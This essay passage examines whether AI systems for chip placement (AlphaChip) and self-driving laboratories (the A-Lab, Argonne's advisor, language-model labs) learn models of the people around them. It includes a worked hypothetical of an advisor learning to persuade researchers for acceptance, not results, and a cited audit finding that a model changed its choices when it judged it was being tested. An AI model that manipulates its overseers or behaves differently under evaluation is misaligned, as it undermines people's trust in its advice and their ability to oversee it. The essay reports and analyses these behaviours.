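No one intervenes while an agent lays out a chip, just as no one does during a plasma discharge. But people design circuits, unlike the laws a plasma obeys. Engineers decided what parts the circuit has and how they connect, wrote the software that prepares it for layout, and chose how to score the result. Information about people can reach the agent through any of these.

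Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or an arithmetic unit. A netlist describes a block by listing its parts and their connections. Most of the parts are standard cells, tiny logic gates that can number in the millions. Up to a few hundred are macros, which are much larger and usually hold memory. Floorplanning means deciding where the macros go. Software then fits the standard cells around them. The wires should be short, because long ones waste power and delay signals. They also shouldn't crowd together, because each area of the chip has room for a limited number.

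Jiang, Songhori and colleagues write in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that human designers typically place macros by trial and error. The designers try a layout, wait up to 72 hours for commercial design software to evaluate it, and try again, sometimes for months.

### One macro at a time

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained an agent to lay out blocks of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

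Before the agent starts, a program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters with as few wires as possible between them. It also divides the block into a grid, with about 30 rows and columns on average. The agent then places the macros one by one, largest first, each centred on a grid cell. It cannot choose a cell where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense. After the last macro, a simple simulation positions the clusters by treating wires as springs that pull connected parts together. The agent receives a reward after this simulation and zero for every earlier step.

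The agent reads the netlist with a graph neural network, which stores a list of numbers for each part. At first, the list describes the part's type, size, position and connections. In each round, the network combines the lists of the two parts joined by each connection, then updates each part's list with the average of the results over its connections. After several rounds, a part's list also reflects its neighbours and their neighbours.

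Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this network on 10,000 examples to predict the reward of finished layouts. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they collected the examples by saving the attempts of a simpler agent as it learned to place five circuits, so none was a human layout. The reward predictor then became the front end of the full agent, which they pre-trained for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks. For a new block, they trained it for up to six more hours.

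On three of the five blocks compared, the agent's layout had shorter wires than the one Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. Its slowest signal missed its deadline by less on all five blocks, but the total time by which signals missed their deadlines was larger on three.

### How the weights pick the winner

The reward is

*R* = −*W* − λ*C* − γ*D*

where *W* is wirelength, *C* is congestion (how full the wiring space is in the most crowded tenth of the grid) and *D* is density (how tightly parts fill the cells). The γ here is a weight, not the discount factor. The agent estimates the length of each wire from the smallest box that contains the parts it connects, as

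(max *x* − min *x* + 1) + (max *y* − min *y* + 1)

and *W* is a scaled total over all the wires.

Suppose four small macros, A, B, C and D, form a ring with wires A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. The grid is 10 by 10, each macro fills 30 percent of a cell, and each boundary between two cells has room for two wires. A "paired" layout puts A and B in one cell and C and D in the next, though the real method would not let macros share a cell. Two wires have length 2 and two have length 3, for a total of 10, and the boundary between the cells is full. A "square" layout gives each macro its own cell in a two-by-two square. All four wires have length 3, for a total of 12, but each boundary is half full. Dividing the totals by 80 (four wires times the grid's width plus height) gives *W* a realistic size.

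| | Paired | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength *W* | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| Congestion *C* | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Density *D* | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Cost with both weights at 0.01 | **0.141** | 0.158 |
| Cost with both weights at 0.5 | 0.925 | **0.550** |

The paired layout scores better until the weights reach about 0.03. The *Nature* paper set both weights to 0.01, while researchers who later tested Google's released code used 0.5, partly on the advice of Google's engineers. Someone has to choose these weights, which set how much extra wire is acceptable in exchange for a less crowded chip.

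### The dispute over AlphaChip

Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement and some changes that make the layout worse, but fewer of those as it goes on. It carries nothing over from one circuit to the next. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared annealing with Google's agent on public circuits, and both annealing and commercial software did better than the agent.

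Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, combined this result with an unpublished study by a second team at Google and concluded that the agent also lagged behind human designers. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Markov had co-written the unpublished study without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. As three of AlphaChip's inventors, they also have a stake in the outcome.

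Their main objection was that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the agent, which they compared to testing AlphaGo before it had seen a game of Go. On Ariane, a public processor design, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to nearly match what a pre-trained one produced in six. Markov had already argued that, according to Google's own instructions, reproducing the results did not require pre-training. He also cited a follow-up paper from Google where pre-training on varied blocks saved time but did not improve the layouts.

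The inventors also objected to the computing budget. Cheng and colleagues had collected experience with 26 processes instead of 512, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and stopped training before it converged.

The other main dispute was about starting positions. To even out the clusters of standard cells, Google's program used rough positions that commercial software had produced in an earlier step. Markov said the *Nature* paper had not disclosed this. In the 2023 tests, using such positions made the wires up to 10 percent shorter than piling all the parts in one place did, so the agent seemed to be getting help from the software it was supposed to beat. Goldie and colleagues replied that the agent never sees these positions, and that piling everything in one place produces bad clusters. When they skipped the step on a TPU block, the wirelength fell slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133.

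Cheng and colleagues then repeated their work to answer these objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, used the pre-trained agent Google had released in 2024, 256 collecting processes, twice the suggested amount of training, and circuits in a newer manufacturing process. Its results supported the inventors on starting positions. Without any position information, the agent produced a layout of Ariane that was about as good as before, with wires 5 percent shorter.

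The critics' other conclusions stood. They tested three circuits in three manufacturing processes each. Annealing beat the pre-trained agent in six of the nine cases on the agent's own reward, though the agent had better total timing in six. For the two larger circuits, the human layouts had better final measurements in five of six cases. These are the results for one of them, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, in the oldest process:

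| Layout by | Cost from the reward formula | Final wirelength | Total of missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained AlphaChip | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns |
| Commercial software | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns |

AlphaChip took 64 hours on a cluster of machines, simulated annealing took 11 hours on one machine, and the commercial software took 20 minutes. Goldie and colleagues had suspected that the commercial software might have borrowed from their method, but a 2019 version of the software did about as well on Ariane as a later one.

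The human layout has the worst score by the reward formula but the best timing and the second-shortest wires. The formula clearly leaves out things the expert knew about. The weights matter here as well, because at 0.01 the same layouts would cost 0.084 for AlphaChip and 0.078 for the human. (This is only an illustration, since the agent had trained with the higher weights and the original program may scale the terms differently.)

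Cheng and colleagues also measured how well the formula predicts the final result, using 30 of the agent's layouts of Ariane. Their figures imply that in about 70 percent of pairs, the layout with the better score also had shorter final wires. The better-scoring layout did better on the worst missed deadline in only 53 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. All 30 layouts had fairly good scores, which can make a real correlation look weaker. Goldie and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of the test for a similar restriction.

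*Nature* began investigating the paper in September 2023 and a year later published an addendum that upheld it. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum and released the pre-trained agent. Markov was not satisfied, because the addendum's new results came from one more confidential block and nobody outside Google can tell whether the agent trained on circuits that others now use to test it.

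The inventors' best evidence comes from inside Google. They report a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in 2020, in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements. The agent's layout came first most often, followed by the human experts' and then the commercial tools'. Google used 10, 15 and 25 of the agent's layouts in three successive generations of TPU, and 7 in a processor for its data centres. Markov suggested that Google might just be using its own product on blocks where quality matters little. Goldie and colleagues answered that TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and that the TPU team was slow to trust the layouts, even after they measured better than the experts'. But Communications of the ACM asked Google for public benchmark results and did not get them.

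The evidence from public circuits is now fairly clearly against AlphaChip. Outsiders can't check its results on Google's own circuits, but its repeated use by a team that would suffer from bad layouts is some evidence that it works there. AlphaChip could do poorly on public circuits and well on Google's if TPU blocks happen to suit the method. Markov offers another possibility, that the agent is useful when it has trained on earlier versions of nearly the same block. It would then be exploiting what one team of designers keeps the same between versions.

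### What designers' habits are worth

Engineers build circuits out of modules, and the parts of a module connect mostly to one another, so a placer that keeps each module together shortens most of the wires. The modules are visible in the netlist even without their names. Lim and coworkers at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained a graph network to find groups of parts that belong together, and used those groups to guide a commercial placer.

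Engineers also reuse designs that work. Ariane's 133 macros are all the same size, and the 324 macros of another test circuit, MemPool, come in only four sizes. An arrangement that suits one set of macros will probably suit its copies. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of this when they joined four copies of Ariane into a circuit with 532 macros. An agent that started from scratch failed to learn it, but one that had practised on single and double copies succeeded.

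Design tools and working practices also affect the netlist. The software that turns an engineer's description into gates already accounts for the block's size and pin positions. When a block proves hard to lay out, the layout engineers may ask the circuit's designers to change it. A netlist can therefore be adapted to the people who used to place it. For example, if they liked to line memories up along the edge, designers may have split large memories into pieces that fit there. An agent that puts the pieces along the edge then scores well partly because the circuit was designed to suit the engineers' habit.

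We can't tell from its layouts whether an agent that exploits all this has a model of the designers. The 2020 paper reports that the pre-trained agent, given a circuit it had never seen, put the standard cells in the middle and the macros around them, in line with experts' intuitions. It had not trained on any expert's layouts. Most likely, the agent and the experts both arrived at this arrangement because it keeps wires short.

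The agent also has little to gain from modeling the designers. It receives sizes and connections, but no module names or engineers' comments. As in the tokamak, a formula determines the reward, so knowing the designers' intentions would not help an ideal agent. A network of limited size does benefit from learning typical patterns, such as that eight identical memories wired to one cluster go well in a column. But this is knowledge about circuits, and it would be just as useful if a machine had designed them. At most it is a very weak model of humans, like the cooling controller's Monday pattern.

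A real model of designers would predict things the netlist doesn't show. Suppose engineers usually enlarge a certain memory in the next version of the chip. An agent that expected this could leave room for it and save them a redesign. AlphaChip has no reason to do this, because its reward depends only on the current layout.

The comparison with simulated annealing gives only a rough idea of how much these habits help, because the two methods differ in many ways. Annealing starts each circuit with no information about how people design chips, yet it beat the pre-trained agent in most cases on the agent's own reward. Anything AlphaChip learned from 20 human-designed blocks was not enough to make up for its weaker search.

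### Practising on artificial circuits

A cleaner test would train two copies of the same agent, one on circuits people designed and one on circuits a program generated. Cheng and colleagues came closest to this, though for a different purpose. They made seven variants of Ariane by flipping it and shifting its pins, trained an agent on those, and compared it with Google's agent, which had trained on 20 different TPU blocks. On Ariane itself, in the 7-nanometre process, Google's agent reached a cost of 0.950 and the agent trained on variants reached 0.967. But nine runs without pre-training averaged 0.949, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so experience with other people's circuits made no measurable difference to the final layout.

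It did seem to help on the circuit with 532 macros. Google's agent reached 0.707 there, compared with 0.772 for an agent trained on variants of the smaller versions, and training from scratch failed. However, the variants were also versions of a circuit that people had designed, and they were much less varied than the TPU blocks, so variety alone could explain the gap.

*Chip Placement with Diffusion Models*, listed in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of automated chip design, trained another kind of model entirely on artificially generated circuits. The model then placed realistic circuits about as well as established methods did. This suggests that much of the skill can be learned without exposure to any designer's habits, although people still wrote the generator and adjusted it until the skill carried over to real circuits. Testing what the habits add would require training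 the same agent for equally long on human-designed circuits and on generated ones with the same numbers and sizes of parts but without the modules and repetition.

### Putting the designers back in

Some recent work is still about circuits rather than people. *TransPlace* (2025) learns placement knowledge that carries over from one circuit to another, and its representation of a layout stays the same when the layout is moved or rotated.

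*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that the quality of a layout also depends on things like power delivery and the empty margin around each macro. It proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead of writing it as a formula. This could fix the mismatch between score and quality seen on BlackParrot, where the expert's layout was among the best but had the worst score.

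A reward learned from experts would also give the agent a human model by design, because it predicts what experts would prefer, like the reward networks used to train chatbots. If experts leave wide margins because some old software failed without them, the learned reward will probably favour wide margins long after the software is gone, and the agent would be learning a habit as if it were a fact about chips. Some algorithms even infer people's preferences from the surroundings they have made, so in principle a netlist alone could be evidence of what its designers wanted.

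The larger change since 2025 is the use of language models in chip design. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in its own chip, Jalapeño. In August, the start-up Architect Labs announced an AI chip that its system had designed in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. So far the design runs on reprogrammable hardware.

AlphaChip's inventors have also turned to language models. Huxiu's industry overview, *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), reports that the AlphaChip team founded Ricursive Intelligence, which was worth $4 billion after its first major funding round. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* says the company trained a language model from scratch to power its chip-design platform. The public version had been trained on 12 trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

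Huxiu argues that the scarcest resource in the field is real designs and engineering experience, most of which chip companies keep to themselves. It expects companies whose agents work inside customers' design processes to do well, partly because the agents accumulate the experience of the customers' engineers. Such an agent has a reason to learn how a particular team works and what it will accept. AlphaChip learned only from the team's finished circuits and a fixed formula that did not include the team's opinion of the result.

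## Self-driving laboratories

AlphaChip could learn about designers only from the circuits they had made. The software in a robotic chemistry laboratory often has more to learn from at the start, because engineers can train it on the tens of thousands of recipes that chemists have published.

In a self-driving laboratory, software proposes an experiment, robots make the sample, instruments measure it, and the software uses the result to update its predictions and choose the next experiment. An automated laboratory that works through a fixed list of experiments lacks this closed loop. At the University of Liverpool, a mobile robot searched for clean-energy catalysts in a closed loop, day and night, for eight days. Its builders wrote in Science in Parliament (2025) that it did experiments at least 200 times as fast as a human researcher.

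Nobody needs to be in the room during a run like that. People do most of their work beforehand, when they choose what to search for, and afterwards, when they interpret the results.

### How the software picks an experiment

*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian optimisation as the most widely adopted method, because it can find good conditions among a vast number of possibilities with relatively few experiments. The method has two parts. The surrogate model is a fast statistical stand-in for the experiment, which predicts the result of any recipe and estimates how far off that prediction might be. The acquisition function scores each recipe using its prediction and uncertainty, and the laboratory runs the recipe with the highest score.

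Suppose a laboratory is baking a powder, its best yield so far is 60 percent, and three furnace temperatures remain to try. For each one, the surrogate predicts a yield μ with standard deviation σ. A common acquisition function is the expected improvement,

EI = (μ − *b*) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *b*)/σ

Here *b* is the best yield so far, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The result is the average number of points by which the trial should beat *b*, counting any worse result as zero.

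| Temperature | Predicted yield μ | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 °C | 62% | 2 | 2.2 |
| 900 °C | 58% | 10 | **3.1** |
| 1,000 °C | 40% | 15 | 0.6 |

The laboratory bakes the next sample at 900 °C, even though the surrogate predicts a higher yield at 800 °C. The lower temperature would probably bring a small gain, but 900 °C might bring a large one.

Say the yield at 900 °C is 72 percent, 14 points above the prediction. In the surrogate, similar temperatures are assumed to give similar yields, so its other predictions rise as well. If its correlation between neighbouring temperatures is 0.6, and the measurement is exact, the prediction for 1,000 °C rises by 0.6 × (15/10) × 14 = 12.6 points, to 52.6. The uncertainty of that prediction falls to 15 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 12. The expected improvement over the new best is now about 0.3 points at 1,000 °C and practically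 nothing at 800 °C. The researchers may well decide that 0.3 points isn't worth another day of furnace time.

BCOOLER, the cooling controller, also estimated its own uncertainty but mostly used it to penalize actions, since a bad guess could overheat a building. In a laboratory, a bad guess usually uses up one crucible of powder, and the result is still informative.

This calculation does not refer to people, although people chose the three temperatures and decided to maximise yield. Their activity can still affect the results. If a technician opens a new jar of an ingredient each Monday, and jars differ slightly, yields will shift from week to week. A surrogate whose only input is temperature treats that shift as noise. It could learn the pattern only if someone added the date or the jar as an input. The method also plans only one experiment at a time, so it does not account for the possibility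 that a researcher might change the goal next month.

### Experiments with many steps

Looking one experiment ahead is not enough when the experiment is a long sequence of steps and an early mistake spoils the later ones. With four options at each step, a 32-step procedure has about 18 billion billion versions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, recommend RL and planning for such procedures, because an RL agent can use intermediate measurements and learn from a reward that arrives only at the end.

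Pure trial and error is rarely practical in a physical laboratory. The tokamak agents practised for millions of steps in a simulator, whereas a furnace may need most of a day to heat and cool one batch of samples. Engineers therefore use simulators or cautious forms of offline RL, which learn from old records of the experiments chemists thought worth doing.

One well-known laboratory does use RL, but only for a task done on a computer. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Its RL agent adjusts the settings of a program that analyses X-ray measurements. The agent took about 85,000 steps in training (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The laboratory's robots did about 21 experiments a day, so 85,000 real experiments would have taken about 11 years.

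### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

The A-Lab became famous for a *Nature* paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Szymanski and colleagues reported that in 17 days the laboratory made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and computed crystal structures. The researchers began with compounds that existed only as calculations and were predicted to be stable or nearly stable. They left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and types of compound that would be awkward to handle. They also removed any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive in air. The researchers picked the 58 of those 146 whose ingredients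 were easy to get.

For each target, the software proposed up to five recipes based on 33,343 published procedures. Its first recipe for one target, the magnesium nickel phosphate MgNi(PO₃)₄, used the most common source of each element, which were magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. For another recipe, it searched for the most similar compound that chemists had made from different ingredients, and found a barium magnesium phosphate. It kept that compound's magnesium oxide and ammonium phosphate, which was not the one in the first recipe, and replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. Another model, trained on published heating data, then suggested temperatures, which averaged about 900 °C.

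These recipe models are much narrower than the language models that direct some newer laboratories. But they predict which ingredients chemists would use, so by the broad definition they are human models. They contain nothing about why a chemist prefers one phosphate to another, but their recipes still produced 35 of the 41 compounds.

Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small grinding balls, dried them, and heated them in one of four furnaces for four hours at full temperature. After the samples cooled, another robot ground them and placed them in an X-ray diffractometer. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks. A neural network predicted which compounds had produced the pattern. To estimate how much of each compound the sample contained, the RL agent then adjusted a calculated pattern until it matched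 the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

If the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory moved on to the next target. Otherwise, ARROWS³ took over, an active-learning algorithm that chooses experiments for the information they will provide. It uses chemical rules instead of a general-purpose surrogate model. It assumes that solids react two at a time, records which pairs react and what they form, and avoids intermediate products that have little tendency to react further.

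For the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first four recipes all produced the same two intermediates at 800 °C. Turning these into the target would release only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom, too little to drive the reaction at a useful speed. ARROWS³ then tried two untested combinations of ingredients. One formed a different intermediate, which would release 77 millielectronvolts per atom in turning into the target, and at 1,000 °C this combination gave a sample that was 75 percent target. The algorithm improved the yield of nine targets in this way, including six that the published recipes had failed to produce.

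ARROWS³ also avoided some experiments by working out their results in advance. Another target had 18 possible sets of ingredients and four temperatures, or 72 possible experiments. One of the ingredients, calcium hydroxide, was already known to turn into calcium oxide below 700 °C, so the laboratory could skip every set containing the hydroxide, which left 48 experiments.

### Whether the materials were new

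Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected soon after the paper appeared. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others to re-examine it in detail. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Their main objection concerns disorder. Databases of computed crystals give every atom a fixed place, because random arrangements take a lot of computation to model. In real crystals, two elements often share the same kind of site at random. One of the A-Lab's targets was a magnesium manganese nickel oxide in which magnesium and nickel each had their own sites. In 1995, chemists had reported a compound with the same composition but with the two metals mixed. Separating the metals should raise one X-ray peak from 33 to 59 percent of the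 strongest peak's height. The measured peak was much lower than the ordered structure would produce, so the robots had probably made a mixture of known compounds, including the disordered one.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab's team had classed as full successes. In 24, they found no evidence of the atomic ordering that would have made the product new. In 18, the calculated diffraction pattern fitted the measurements very badly. In three, the A-Lab's analysis had identified the right compound, but chemists had already reported it. Five of the products were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians. In their view, the underlying mistake was looking for evidence of the target without checking whether known compounds could explain the same pattern.

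Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reported that he provided more data and argued that it confirmed the laboratory had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about the quality of the analysis, but not to the complaint about novelty, since the paper's title included the word "novel".

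*Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports that *Nature* published a correction in January 2026. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had also refitted all the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the results. The corrected article has a new title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

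| | Original, 2023 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about novelty | No earlier report known for 52 of 58 targets | Targets absent from the recipe models' training data; earlier reports of the same or similar compositions exist for many |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%), with 4 more inconclusive |
| Made from literature-based recipes | 35 of 41 | 30 of 36 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

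The missing target is a zinc chromium iron oxide that had been in the training data by mistake.

The correction concedes most of the critics' point about novelty but maintains that the laboratory made most of its targets. The two sides are partly counting different things. The corrected article states near the start that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success, a rule that the original gave only in its methods. Under that rule, the critics' commonest objection no longer makes a synthesis a failure. The new count of 36 is more credible than the old 41, because the authors this time checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern. (These are not quite the same 36 products that the critics discussed.)

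X-ray measurements alone could not have settled whether a material was new. A material is new only in comparison with what chemists have already made and recorded, and they don't always agree on how different it has to be. Leeman and colleagues give the example of silicon with a trace of another element, which one field may treat as a separate material and another may not. The A-Lab's software was optimised for yield, so predicting such judgements would not have improved its score. A laboratory that rewarded its software for novelty would be rewarding it partly for predicting what chemists accept as new.

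The episode also complicates Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits. The A-Lab had no model of its reviewers, yet *Nature*'s reviewers accepted a claim that later had to be withdrawn. It had no equivalent of a cooling plant's electricity meter and relied on its own analysis software, which made mistakes. The outside chemists caught the errors because the patterns were public and the chemists knew what else could have produced them.

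The problem goes beyond one laboratory. In a November seminar abstract, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) warned that prediction tools still often misclassify known disordered compounds as new ordered ones.

### An advisor that calls in the researchers

The A-Lab's researchers mostly judged the results after the run. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago have instead involved people during the run. In *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025) added an "AI advisor" to Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne, and used it to improve a plastic that conducts both ions and electrons.

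The advisor analyses the results as they arrive. If performance declines, it offers the researchers the option to change the strategy for choosing experiments or redefine the range of conditions, which they can accept or ignore. Jie Xu, who led the work, said in UChicago PME's *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control* that AI is excellent at this kind of analysis but poor at making decisions from a few data points, which experienced researchers do well. In one case described in 01net's *Argonne-led AI “Adviser” Accelerates Robotic Design of Advanced Electronic Materials*, the advisor identified the speed of depositing the film as important, the researchers investigated it more broadly, and performance improved again.

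After 64 trials, the best film scored 1,275 on a standard measure that combines how easily charge moves through a material with how much charge the material can store. This was 150 percent higher than the score for films made by spin-coating, the usual method, which spreads the liquid into a thin layer on a spinning plate. The team studied ten representative samples in detail and traced the higher storage to wider gaps between the polymer's layers and a larger surface area for its volume. They also found a previously unknown crystal form of the polymer, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/AE accelerates electronic polymer discovery*.

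The 150 percent gain compares two ways of making a film. It doesn't show how much the advisor or the researchers contributed. A fairer test of the advisor would run the same robots for another 64 trials with a fixed strategy and nobody to consult.

The researchers' choices change which experiments the software can run, but the advisor doesn't currently learn from those choices. Henry Chan, who also led the work, described the interaction as mostly one-way. He wants future versions to learn from what people do, "modeling the way of human decision-making". The developers would then be deliberately adding a model of humans.

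With only 64 trials, a researcher's sense of where to look next is valuable evidence, and the advisor could use it while the researcher sleeps. But a system that copies researchers' decisions may also copy their mistakes, and Argonne lists reducing cognitive bias among the advisor's benefits.

Training an advisor on people's responses could also teach it what persuades them. Suppose researchers accept 80 percent of its suggestions to narrow the range of conditions and 40 percent of its suggestions to widen it. Suppose also that narrowing improves the material 20 percent of the time and widening improves it 50 percent of the time. A suggestion to narrow then leads to an improvement 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2), and a suggestion to widen does so 20 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.5). An advisor rewarded for acceptance would learn to suggest narrowing, even though suggestions to widen lead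 to improvements more often.

If training rewarded the advisor for the material's measured performance, it would learn to suggest widening. But if a different wording raised acceptance of that suggestion to 60 percent, improvements would follow 30 percent of the time, so training would favour the new wording, whether it explained the evidence better or just sounded more confident. An accurate instrument doesn't remove this incentive, because the advisor's suggestions have no effect until a person accepts them. Google's 2016 cooling system also worked through suggestions, though nothing published indicates that either system learned to persuade anyone.

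### What people still do, and what the software observes

Self-driving laboratories still need a lot of human work. At the A-Lab, people load vials, crucibles and bottles of powder before each campaign, refill the powders, clean the X-ray sample holders when the clean ones run out, and make repairs. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, errors interrupted work at an average rate of 3.9 percent, according to Szymanski and colleagues. Most of the errors were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, and each one paused the task until a person stepped in. The laboratory lost about 0.5 percent of its samples to broken crucibles.

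This was still partly true in 2026. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a jammed rack at night triggers an alert to a sleeping graduate student, who can look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. People still set the direction of the research and decide what to test.

Some of their decisions limit what the software can learn. Chemistry World compared closed loops to looking for lost keys under a lamppost, because they favour chemistry that is easy to automate. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make. Longer heating or a second grinding might have helped, but neither was among the algorithm's options. When the researchers reground or reheated those samples by hand, they obtained two more of the targets. Safety can impose similar limits. Chemistry World argued that a person should decide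 how to proceed if the data point towards higher temperatures.

Chen and colleagues add that many experiments in soft materials partly fail or give borderline results, and that people then have to revise the goals, labels or constraints. The algorithm that chooses experiments gets no information about most of this work. The last column below is partly inferred from how the A-Lab's software works.

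| Human task | Example at the A-Lab | What the choosing algorithm receives |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the search space | Picking targets and ingredients | The options, without the reasons |
| Safety | Leaving out toxic and radioactive elements | Nothing, since those options never appear |
| Loading and cleaning | Refilling powders | At most a change in yield if a new batch differs |
| Repair | Clearing jams, removing broken crucibles | A late or missing result |
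| Checking results | Refitting X-ray patterns after the run | Nothing |

Repairs are the most likely of these to give the software a reason to learn about people, provided it can also choose when to run an experiment. Suppose a sticky powder gives a yield of 80 percent but jams the dispenser in 30 percent of runs. By day, a technician clears the jam and saves the sample. At night, the sample spoils and counts as zero, so the average yield falls to 56 percent. A powder that flows freely gives 65 percent at any hour. If half the runs are at night, software that ignores the time should always use the sticky powder, for an average of 68 percent. Software that knows the time can use the sticky powder by day and the free-flowing one at night, for an average of 72.5 percent. Knowing the technician's working hours therefore raises the average yield by 4.5 points, and the software could learn those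 hours from the pattern of failures.

The software may also begin to receive the results of human checks. Dairaghi reports that, since the dispute, the group behind the A-Lab has published a method of X-ray analysis that flags ambiguous results for a human expert. If the laboratory fed the expert's verdicts back to the algorithm as measured yields, the algorithm would learn from her judgement as well as from the X-rays. Suppose she approves 90 percent of ambiguous patterns from lead compounds and 50 percent of those from phosphates, but the true rate is 50 percent for both. A surrogate trained on her verdicts would overestimate the yield of lead compounds, and the laboratory would make more of them.

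## Laboratories directed by language models

Many newer automated laboratories use a language model to plan experiments. The model has trained on a vast amount of human writing, including chemists' papers and their complaints about referees. It might therefore guess a bias such as an expert's leniency towards lead compounds before the laboratory has baked any samples. An experiment-choosing algorithm without this training would need many of the expert's verdicts to learn the same bias.

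It was easy to show that the cooling plant's readings contained information about people, but hard to show that the controller had learned any of it. A language model, by contrast, already has an extensive model of humans when it starts work in a laboratory, even if no people are present. It is still unclear whether laboratory work gives the agent a reason to use that knowledge, and whether anything short of retraining from scratch would remove it.

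A language model may also recognise that people are testing it. cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. BCOOLER could not have done this, because its networks received the same 50 sensor readings on trial days as on ordinary days.

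### From Coscientist to the cloud laboratory

In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented Coscientist, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes as GPT-4 combined with literature search, code execution and laboratory automation. Given a request in ordinary English, Coscientist looked up how to run two well-known reactions and wrote code for a liquid-dispensing robot. People moved the plates between instruments by hand but made none of the decisions. ChemCrow, from the same year, gave a language model 18 chemistry tools and carried out a few syntheses in a workflow that experts had designed.

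Investors and large companies then began backing such laboratories. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, launched in September 2025 with $300 million to build AI scientists and laboratories for them to run. That December, Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain built around its Gemini models. The start-up Lila Sciences trains a reasoning model with RL, partly on its own data. Scientific American reported Lila's claim that it had developed an experimental cancer therapy for about 1 percent of the cost of the leading effort, and noted that the claim comes from a company case study. The A-Lab now also has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments.

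In these systems the language model rarely moves a robot arm itself. Chen and colleagues suggest using it as a high-level controller that proposes plans for ordinary software to check and carry out. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks give the fullest account of such an arrangement.

### Six rounds with GPT-5

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing living cells. The mixture contains lysate (the working contents of broken-up bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 look for the cheapest way to make a gram of protein. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from its brightness.

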